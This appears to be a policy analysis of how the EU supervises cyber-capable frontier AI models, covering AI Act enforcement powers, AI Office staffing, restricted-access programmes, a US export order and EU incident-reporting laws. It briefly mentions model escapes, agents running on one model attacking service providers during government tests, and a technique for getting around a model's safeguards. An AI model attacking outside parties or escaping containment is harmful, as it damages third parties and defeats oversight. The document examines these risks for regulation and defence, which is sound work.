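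The Advisory Forum is considering whether to advise on AI agents. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. ENISA can explain how attackers work, but it has no say over whether a model stays on the market.

The AI Office also depends on tips, and has opened a secure channel for people who work with model providers to report violations and another for companies that build products on those models. The first may be more useful for cyber risk, because a developer's engineers know about model escapes and near misses that outsiders have not noticed.

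### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed who supervises AI systems built from models, but left supervision of the models themselves unchanged. The law firm Cuatrecasas identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office's new role began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

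The AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep several areas listed in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, including AI in products under EU safety legislation, some high-risk uses, and systems for law enforcement, border management, courts and certain financial institutions.

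Suppose OpenAI sells a coding agent that runs on Astra. The AI Office supervises both the agent and the model. If a Portuguese start-up builds its own agent on Astra to probe customers' networks for weaknesses, the Portuguese authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If the start-up's agent carried out an attack, both authorities might have to investigate, because the fault could be in the model's safeguards or in the tools the start-up added.

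It makes sense for a single body to supervise both OpenAI's model and the company's own agent, since a model's ability to attack depends heavily on its tools. The practical gain may be small, however, because most of the Act's duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, and an agent does not become high-risk merely because it can find software flaws. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's competence must report serious incidents directly to the office, as the law firm Abreu Advogados notes in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

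### From a request for information to a fine

| Power over models | Article | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and complaints | 89 | The AI Office checks compliance; companies that build on a model can complain about its provider |
| Alerts | 90 | The Scientific Panel warns of a suspected systemic risk |
| Requests for information | 91 | The provider must supply documents and answers |
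| Evaluation | 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints, tests the model |
| Measures | 93 | The provider must comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company before sending the request.

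McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, writes that the Commission may question AI companies' staff during investigations. Mondaq describes this power more narrowly, as part of inspections of the AI systems for which the AI Office has exclusive competence. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no such power. In a case about a model alone, the Commission would therefore have to rely on people who agreed to talk, although an engineer's account of how a test environment failed could reveal more than a written reply from the company's lawyers.

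The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. For a systemic-risk investigation, it does not have to request information first, which could save weeks if a new model turns out to be much better at hacking than its provider expected.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. The access the Commission demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may cover the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. If the testers at the company behind Kestrel, the imagined model of earlier sections, have a version that does not refuse hacking requests, the Commission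 can ask for that version too. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider cannot obstruct a long cyber test with a slow connection.

The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. This stops the provider from studying the tests and preparing its next model for them. The logs could also reveal an intruder misusing the Commission's access, so without them the Commission would need good monitoring of its own.

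Most evaluations of cyber skill will probably need outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem because the field is small. Irregular, for example, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they would give the company under investigation, or its competitors, easy grounds to object. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly and can keep a standing list of other experts, which would save time in an urgent case.

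Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk. The Commission can require risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The AI Office therefore needs the skill to test a model before it can use this power. During talks with the Commission, a provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

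Withdrawing a model works best when the provider runs it on its own servers and can cut off customers in the EU. An attacker elsewhere could still use the model against European networks, unless the provider withdrew it worldwide. A recall also cannot remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it initially finds, on the face of the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. It therefore could not use this power against a very dangerous model whose provider has met every duty. A company might also challenge the power itself, because Article 101 requires the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards",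 and a ban on a product arguably goes beyond that.

### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, although the fine must still be proportionate.

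The maximum fine of 7% in Article 99, with an alternative limit of €35 million, applies to prohibited AI practices such as social scoring. Some reports wrongly give 7% as the maximum for model providers.

To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, gave incomplete or misleading information, ignored a required measure, or refused access for an evaluation. It must take into account commitments under the Code of Practice, so signing the code could reduce a fine.

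For a company whose revenue doubles in a year, a fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover may cost less than delaying a release by a few months. Losing access to the EU market is probably a stronger threat. The fine is more useful for making companies answer questions and open their models to testing, because the maximum for refusing is the same as for breaching the safety duties.

### The provider's right to defend itself

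Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules. Before the Commission imposes a measure, the provider has at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission must give its reasons for the measure.

Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The company then has access to the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company can read confidential documents in full but may not share the contents with its staff. The regulation also sets time limits for imposing and collecting fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

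Twenty-one days may be too few if the dispute is about a test. A company accused of underestimating its model's hacking ability may need to run new evaluations, and the Code's period for these is 20 business days, or about four weeks. The Commission can allow more time and should do so in such a case.

In April, the technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models in its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026). Protection is especially important for cyber-capable models, because each additional copy of the weights could be stolen. The adopted text requires experts to maintain security protocols and lets a provider object to an expert. However, an objection will lead the Commission to end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails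 the legal criteria.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What the Commission has asked since August

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, had complained that Europe responded to the Hugging Face break-in with silence.

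The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. He writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Virkkunen described those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

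- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor use of a model after its release.

These are sensible first questions about cyber risk, because theft and poor monitoring would both undermine the safeguards companies rely on. Virkkunen added that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A company's absence from the list therefore does not mean the Commission was satisfied with its conduct.

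Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv and Mondaq write that more than 30 received questions about copyright. Borak gives the same number for requests about safety, security and training together. On 1 September, a Commission spokesperson also gave that number for all the requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

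TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying in October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. "More than 30" is therefore best read as the approximate total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission had also sent companies guidance on how external evaluations should work, which gave them some indication of what it expects.

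The Commission followed up in the autumn by sending OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer incidents. By early December it had announced no evaluation, required measure or fine under these rules. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups call for the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to market removal. Four months is a short time to prepare a case that could end up in court, but the Commission can evaluate a model without accusing its provider of anything. It would have learned more about cyber risk by testing Astra than from another exchange of letters.

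### How many people do the work

The published staff figures differ by date and by what they count.

| Date in 2026 | Whole AI Office | Staff on safety or evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 140 | 40 | Agence Europe |
| Late July | 145 | 38 | Tech Policy Press |
| Late July | not given | 36 | Stan |
| October | about 125 | not given | AFP |

The figures for safety staff are close enough to describe the same group. Agence Europe took its figures from Virkkunen's answer to a parliamentary question about Mythos, and Tech Policy Press got its own from a Commission official. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) refers to the evaluation unit. Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance. The lower total in October could reflect departures, vacancies or a different way of counting, and there is no good reason to assume that the office shrank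 by 20 people in three months.

The Commission has proposed 38 enforcement posts, in addition to the 38 people already in the safety team. Tech Policy Press explains that the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil presented them at the end of July as a new team about to start work. Filling them all would make the AI Office about a quarter larger than it was in July.

The team has 38 people to question about 10 companies on safety, or fewer than four per company. They also have to cover biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, and some of them have to prepare evaluations. Building Zero Energy alone took AISI five months. The AI Office can probably read model reports carefully and challenge weak reasoning, but it would struggle to repeat the companies' cyber tests across the market without outside help.

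Touzet, who put the number of people working on enforcement at about 35, wants them to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and suggests cyber risk as one starting point. That seems right for now, though it leaves less attention for smaller developers, including those whose open-weight models may soon have similar capabilities.

### What the UK institute has that the AI Office lacks

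AISI, part of the UK government's technology department, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The AI Office may have a similar number of employees in total, but its work also includes legal compliance, international affairs and support for European AI companies.

Pay explains part of the difference. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, well above ordinary British civil service salaries but far below what leading AI companies pay. The AI Office recruits under the EU's general staff rules and advertised its first specialist jobs in 2024 as contract posts on the standard pay scale. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap, but the office cannot simply raise its offer to hire a specialist, such as someone who knows how to build a cyber range.

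AISI has no power to demand access to a model, order changes or fine anyone. Developers give it access voluntarily, in some cases before release and with the cyber safeguards switched off. They do so because its testers find weaknesses and because a good working relationship with a government is useful. A company could still withdraw access after an embarrassing result. AISI has published harsh findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that relying on developers for access has not stopped it from criticising them, although outsiders cannot see which findings it withholds.

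Unlike AISI, the AI Office can insist on access to the weights, but it has published no comparable test. If it copied AISI's voluntary arrangements, it would give up its main advantage. It could more usefully copy AISI's specialist pay, long tests with large computing budgets, and prompt publication. AISI's tests have also gone wrong, as when agents running on Mythos attacked service providers, so a European testing body would need strict containment from the start.

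### Four ways to organise oversight

The simplest choice is a larger AI Office, and the Commission has proposed more posts for it. In the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament argued for enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, according to its summary *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The European Parliament records that, under the final law, the Commission will give the AI Office adequate human, financial and technical resources. "Adequate" is a weak promise without a number. In October, after the law had passed, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

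This option would be fast and avoid duplication, because the office already has the legal powers and the companies' documents. But more posts would bring expertise only if the pay attracted qualified people.

The Commission's weakness as a supervisor is its limited independence. It negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, which gives it a political reason to be lenient with them. After it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission also wants European companies to build competing models, which gives it an industrial reason to be lenient with a company such as Mistral. In her October remarks, Virkkunen called building such models the most important task. No published evidence shows that either reason has affected a decision under the AI Act, but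 an outsider would find such influence hard to detect.

An agency independent of the Commission would reduce that problem. Parliament asked for one in its June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, which described the AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final law put the office inside the Commission. An agency could have its own budget line and a director the Commission could not easily remove. It could still struggle to recruit unless legislators also gave it different pay rules.

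Creating an EU agency for AI would be slow. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021. Legislators adopted the law in 2024, the authority began work in 2025, and it is due to supervise financial firms directly from 2028. On a comparable timetable, an AI agency proposed in 2027 would start direct supervision in 2034. The Court of Justice also limits how much discretion legislators can give agencies, and deciding whether a cyber risk is acceptable requires a lot of discretion. The European Medicines Agency assesses drugs, but the Commission authorises them. If an AI agency worked the same way, its technical judgement would be protected from politics, but the Commission's final decision would not.

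During the transition, the agency's work would also overlap with the AI Office's. The Omnibus gave the AI Office the task of supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models, and soon afterwards someone would have to decide whether the task should stay there or move to the agency.

Alternatively, scientists at a separate EU testing institute could measure what a model can do, and the Commission would decide how to respond. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned for years for a "CERN for AI", a large public research centre named after the European physics laboratory. The centre would mainly do research, but it could also have enough staff and computers to test frontier models. The open letter makes a more limited demand, for EU capacity to verify providers' claims about their computing use and test results. Either a separate institute or the AI Office could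 do this.

The UK's experience suggests that an institute can start quickly if it needs no enforcement powers. The British government announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into AISI that November. An EU institute could obtain models through the Commission's powers under Article 92, so it would not depend on the companies' goodwill. It would need a right to publish its findings, since otherwise the Commission could ignore an inconvenient result. The main drawback is that it would duplicate the AI Office's safety team and the evaluation capacity that the Commission is already planning. Moving the team's testers into the institute would avoid much of this, but the AI Office would need to keep enough experts to understand the results.

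Uuk reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. France has INESIA, which since 2025 has brought together the state's cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and other public bodies to evaluate AI. Working through such institutes would be quick and would use people the Commission could not recruit to Brussels. The Commission could appoint the institutes as independent experts if they met the conditions, which would give them access they cannot demand on their own.

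National institutes would vary in independence. A French institute has no obvious motive to spare OpenAI, but the French government has a strong interest in Mistral's success, so another country's institute should test Mistral's models. Expertise also varies, and many member states have no comparable body. If each institute ran its own programme, companies would face repeated tests and would have to protect more access points against theft. The Commission would need to assign one lead institute to each model and require the others to accept its results unless they had a specific reason to doubt them.

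For the next year or two, the strongest arrangement is for an enlarged AI Office to make the decisions and appoint national institutes to do much of the testing, with their main findings made public. This needs no new law. A permanent testing institute could grow out of that work if the national bodies proved too few or too uneven. An independent agency would become easier to justify if the Commission dropped a well-supported case under trade pressure, or treated a European developer more gently than an American one on similar evidence.

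## European access to restricted models and the defence of exposed systems

European defenders depend on US companies and officials for access to the strongest cyber models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 2026, five months after Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to selected partners. The AI Act does not entitle European organisations to use such models for defence, and the Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 offers only guidance on access. The binding EU rules on cyber defence apply to companies that make or run software, and they set fixed deadlines for reporting attacks but not for repairing flaws.

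### How structured access works

Structured access means giving a model, or its cyber functions, only to vetted users under set conditions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the best-known example, which began in April with Mythos Preview. The eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

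In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It looked for organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a large software supplier has a much better chance of admission than a regional hospital that uses its products.

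Members accept several conditions:

- They must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access.
- They may use the model only for defence, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* notes. This includes searching their own code for flaws and simulating attacks on their own systems.
- Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse.
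- They pay for use once their free credits run out. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits at the start.

The data condition could deter some European operators. When a power company scans its control software, it sends the code to an American company and gets back a list of unrepaired flaws, and the American company keeps both for a month. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a planned system will run the monitoring on data that customers store themselves.

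In October, Anthropic opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Glasswing members move into a "Specialized Access" tier. Everyone else can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the customer's status determines what the model will do.

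OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said when it released the model that it would use Daybreak to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

The US government also influences who gets access to restricted models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that in June an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing.

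Selective access gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, but that time is short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### How ENISA came to test Mythos and Astra

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament pressed for ENISA to test the new models, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. Late that month Anthropic proposed giving the agency access. Techzine reported on 1 June that ENISA was joining Glasswing, but the agency did not get access until about three months later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over the type and scope of access, which US restrictions on foreign users then complicated.

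On 10 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay from the model's release to selected partners in June. The US order explains only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had not yet agreed on terms when the order arrived.

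ENISA has also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, Regnier said, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Punto Informatico reports that ENISA got Astra about a week after its launch and is testing both Astra and Mythos. Regnier did not say in the statement whether OpenAI had removed the safeguards. ENISA would learn much less about what an attacker could do with a stolen or jailbroken copy if its own version refused hacking requests.

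The access to Mythos was already out of date when the Commission announced it. Bloomberg reports that neither ENISA nor the UK's AISI got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter. If AISI was also excluded, the reason was probably not hostility to the EU. ENISA's access may have improved in October, since all three tiers of Anthropic's programme include Mythos 5.1 and later models, but this depends on whether Anthropic treats the agency as an ordinary Glasswing member.

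### What the US order said

On 12 June 2026, days after Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. It made no exception for allies. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm US Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which was 11:21 pm on a Friday in Brussels. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

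The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

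The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq considers the order unprecedented because it treats remote use of a model as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress is considering a bill that would let the department treat remote use as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

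A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model that sparked cybersecurity*). The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions that month. Anthropic later announced that the controls on Mythos 5 had been lifted, and restored access first to a set of US organisations.

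None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. A European agency therefore had no text to consult, no chance to comment and no procedure for requesting its own exemption. An agency using Mythos to contain an attack that Friday night would have lost the tool without warning.

### What the AI Act can demand when a provider withholds a model

The AI Act does not oblige a company to offer its model to anyone in the EU. The Code of Practice lists staged access among the safeguards a provider can use, so withholding a model may be part of complying with the law. The demands the Commission can make depend on how completely the provider has withheld the model.

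If the model comes from its own training run and nobody in the EU can use it, the provider can argue that it never placed the model on the EU market. The duties for systemic-risk models would then not apply, although it is disputed whether they cover testing and internal use.

If a provider gives even a few European organisations access to a model, the model is probably on the market, because the law sets no minimum number of customers. The provider could object that a free preview for selected testers is not supply in the course of business, but that argument would be hard to maintain once it published prices, as Anthropic has done for Mythos.

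The Commission has its strongest case for regulating a model that is unavailable in Europe when the provider sells a version with cyber safeguards there. The Commission's guidelines count versions from one pre-training run as one model. Under them, if Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 in the EU, it also owes the duties for Mythos 5.2, even if no European organisation has access to Mythos. The Commission could use Article 92 to demand the version without safeguards for an evaluation. Anthropic could challenge this reading because the guidelines are not binding, but it has described the two as one underlying model, which would weaken its challenge.

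An evaluation under Article 92 can show whether the provider assessed the danger properly, but it does not give a hospital or a software maker the right to use the model to look for flaws. EU competition law can force a dominant company to supply others, but only in exceptional cases and usually after years of proceedings.

Punto Informatico calls ENISA's access one of the first applications of Article 55. This seems mistaken, because the power to demand access to a model comes from Article 92. Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that it was negotiated.

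A conflict with US law would be harder to resolve. If the Commission demanded access to Mythos for an evaluation while an order like that of 12 June was in force, Anthropic would have to either risk an EU fine or break US export law. A foreign order does not cancel a duty under EU law, but Anthropic might withdraw the model from Europe, leaving the Commission without access or an evaluation.

### The Commission's Action Plan

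The Commission set out its response on 7 July in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy document without binding force. It contains nine key actions:

| Action | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cyber risk | Commission | 2027 |
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission, ENISA | End of 2026 |
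| Secure testing platform | ENISA, Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and safe use of AI | ENISA | From third quarter of 2026 |
| Better vulnerability management | Commission, member states, ENISA, industry | From third quarter of 2026 |
| First campaign to repair critical open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 |
| Grand Challenge, a competition on AI-assisted repair of flaws | Commission | End of 2026 |
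| Access to the computing power of AI Factories | Commission, member states | No date |
| Training for security staff | Commission, member states, industry | End of 2026 |

The EU needs the evaluation capacity because most leading outside evaluators of frontier models are based elsewhere. The Commission will invite bids to set it up and will propose criteria for evaluators under the Code of Practice. The new body will test models and safeguards and warn early of new dangers, but it will not certify that models comply with the AI Act. The plan does not specify its budget or staffing, so it is hard to judge whether it could build tests as demanding as AISI's.

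The access blueprint will give providers guidance on whom to admit and how. The Commission accepts that safety can justify restricting a model, but objects that providers often do not disclose their criteria. The blueprint is to set criteria for each type of organisation, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers. It should also encourage providers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and describe what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states.

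The testing platform will let operators try AI tools on simulated power grids or hospital networks. Participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. An organisation that Anthropic has turned away therefore cannot use the platform to test Mythos.

The Commission wants ENISA's vulnerability database and reporting platform to handle many more discovered flaws. It also asks member states to update their policies on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing it. EU-wide guidance should help makers and users decide which flaws to fix first.

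The open-source campaign addresses a weakness common to many sectors. The Commission cites an industry report in which 80% to 89% of the codebases examined in several critical sectors contained high-risk or critical flaws. Volunteers often maintain the open-source components in such software. ENISA will match their projects with sponsors, such as governments or manufacturers, that can lend staff or AI tools. Sponsorship is voluntary, so the most important projects may not attract the most help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a similar effort, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers.

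The plan includes €200 million of EU research and digital funding for AI and cybersecurity through 2027, when the current EU budget period ends. The European Innovation Council's fund will also invest in cyber and AI companies as part of €100 million for defence technology. The Commission estimates that building frontier models in Europe would take hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private. The €200 million is at most 0.2% of that, which could pay for useful defensive tools but not for a European equivalent of Mythos.

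In late November the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*. The fund appears to be the investment vehicle that the plan announced, one of the larger funding ideas. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

The other items due in 2026 were due by the end of December. In early December it was unclear whether the Commission or ENISA had finished any of them, including the access blueprint and the testing platform. The "blueprint" that the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI presented on 30 November is a different one, about using AI in industry.

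### Laws for software makers and operators

Three other EU laws protect the systems an attacker would target. They apply whether a person or a model finds a security flaw, and whether or not the model is on the EU market.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected hardware to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect their products' security. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and repair vulnerabilities "without delay" throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. The Act largely exempts open-source software developed outside any business. Foundations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties.

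NIS2 is a directive on the security of essential services in 18 sectors, including energy, health, transport and public administration. It mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations, which must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. Member states must write it into national law, and in the plan the Commission called on them to do so urgently. They can choose whether to include local authorities, so a town hall may have no duties under the directive.

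The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets stricter rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must test their systems, and the most important firms must also undergo simulated attacks.

| Law | What triggers a report | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
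| NIS2 | A significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the second report |
| DORA | A major IT incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the second report |

For the first two laws, the 24 and 72 hours run from the moment the organisation becomes aware of the problem.

### One vulnerability from discovery to repair

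Suppose a security firm uses Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, to examine remote-access software that a German company sells to hospitals and banks. Kestrel finds a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server and builds a working exploit in the firm's laboratory.

- Day 0: the security firm confirms the flaw. Neither it nor the German company has to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, because no criminal has used it.
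- Day 2: the firm tells the German company privately.
- Day 30: the company releases a repair.
- Day 31: criminals compare the old and new versions with a model of their own, work out what changed, and write an exploit.
- Day 33: the company learns of the first attacks. It must send an early warning by day 34, a fuller notification by day 36, and a final report by day 44, since the repair has been available since day 30.
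- Day 40: criminals break into a hospital that has not yet installed the repair. If the hospital notices the same day, its NIS2 reports are due by days 41 and 43, with a final report about a month later.
- Day 51: the hospital installs the repair, after testing that it does not disrupt patient care.

If the criminals also break into a bank's systems, and the bank notices at 9 am and classifies the incident as major at 11 am, its first report under DORA is due by 3 pm.

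The two longest delays are the 28 days to produce the repair and the 21 days to install it, and the law sets no fixed limit on either. The duty to repair "without delay" does not yet apply. NIS2 requires operators to handle vulnerabilities, but how quickly they must do so depends on a judgement about risk. The criminals needed one day to exploit the difference between the two versions, and better models will shorten that time further.

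Faster discovery also creates a backlog of repairs. If Kestrel finds 100 flaws and the company's engineers can repair five a week, repairing them all takes 20 weeks, or 140 days. Many researchers publish flaws after 90 days, when the company would still have more than a third left to fix. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in the first weeks of Glasswing, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing them is now the bottleneck.

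The reporting deadlines become harder to meet when attackers exploit many of these flaws at once. Ten exploited vulnerabilities in separate products could require 30 reports, and the engineers who write them may also have to fix the flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, but not larger ones. ENISA and the national response teams would also have to sort the urgent reports from the rest.

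A warning sent within the 24-hour deadline may still come too late for the first victims, because an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run in AISI's Zero Energy test could be over before the deadline expires. The warning could still protect other organisations.

A fixed deadline for patching would be simple to enforce but could cause harm. A hospital that rushes an update might disable its own equipment, and a maker that must fix 100 flaws by the same date may fix them badly. Guidance on which flaws to fix first, as the Commission proposes, seems better for now, provided supervisors check whether operators follow it. TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog* reports that ENISA rated the EU's cyber threat level "substantial" for 2025 and 2026 and asked for strict enforcement of existing laws.

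### Recommendations, and dependence on Washington

Critics often object that the Action Plan consists mainly of recommendations, voluntary schemes and calls for bids. The Commission concedes in the plan that the access blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers". The blueprint would not have required Anthropic to give ENISA access sooner, explain a refusal or warn European users of a shutdown.

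The European Commission replies that the binding rules already exist. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the legal framework as fit for the age of AI and points to the AI Act and the laws on software and critical services. Virkkunen said that the EU should "harness and focus" the capabilities and laws it already has.

This answer is convincing as it applies to software makers and operators, who would gain little from another law before the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. It is weaker on access, because none of the laws the Commission lists gives European defenders a right to use a model. Lawmakers would have to decide in new legislation whether to make access conditions a legal duty.

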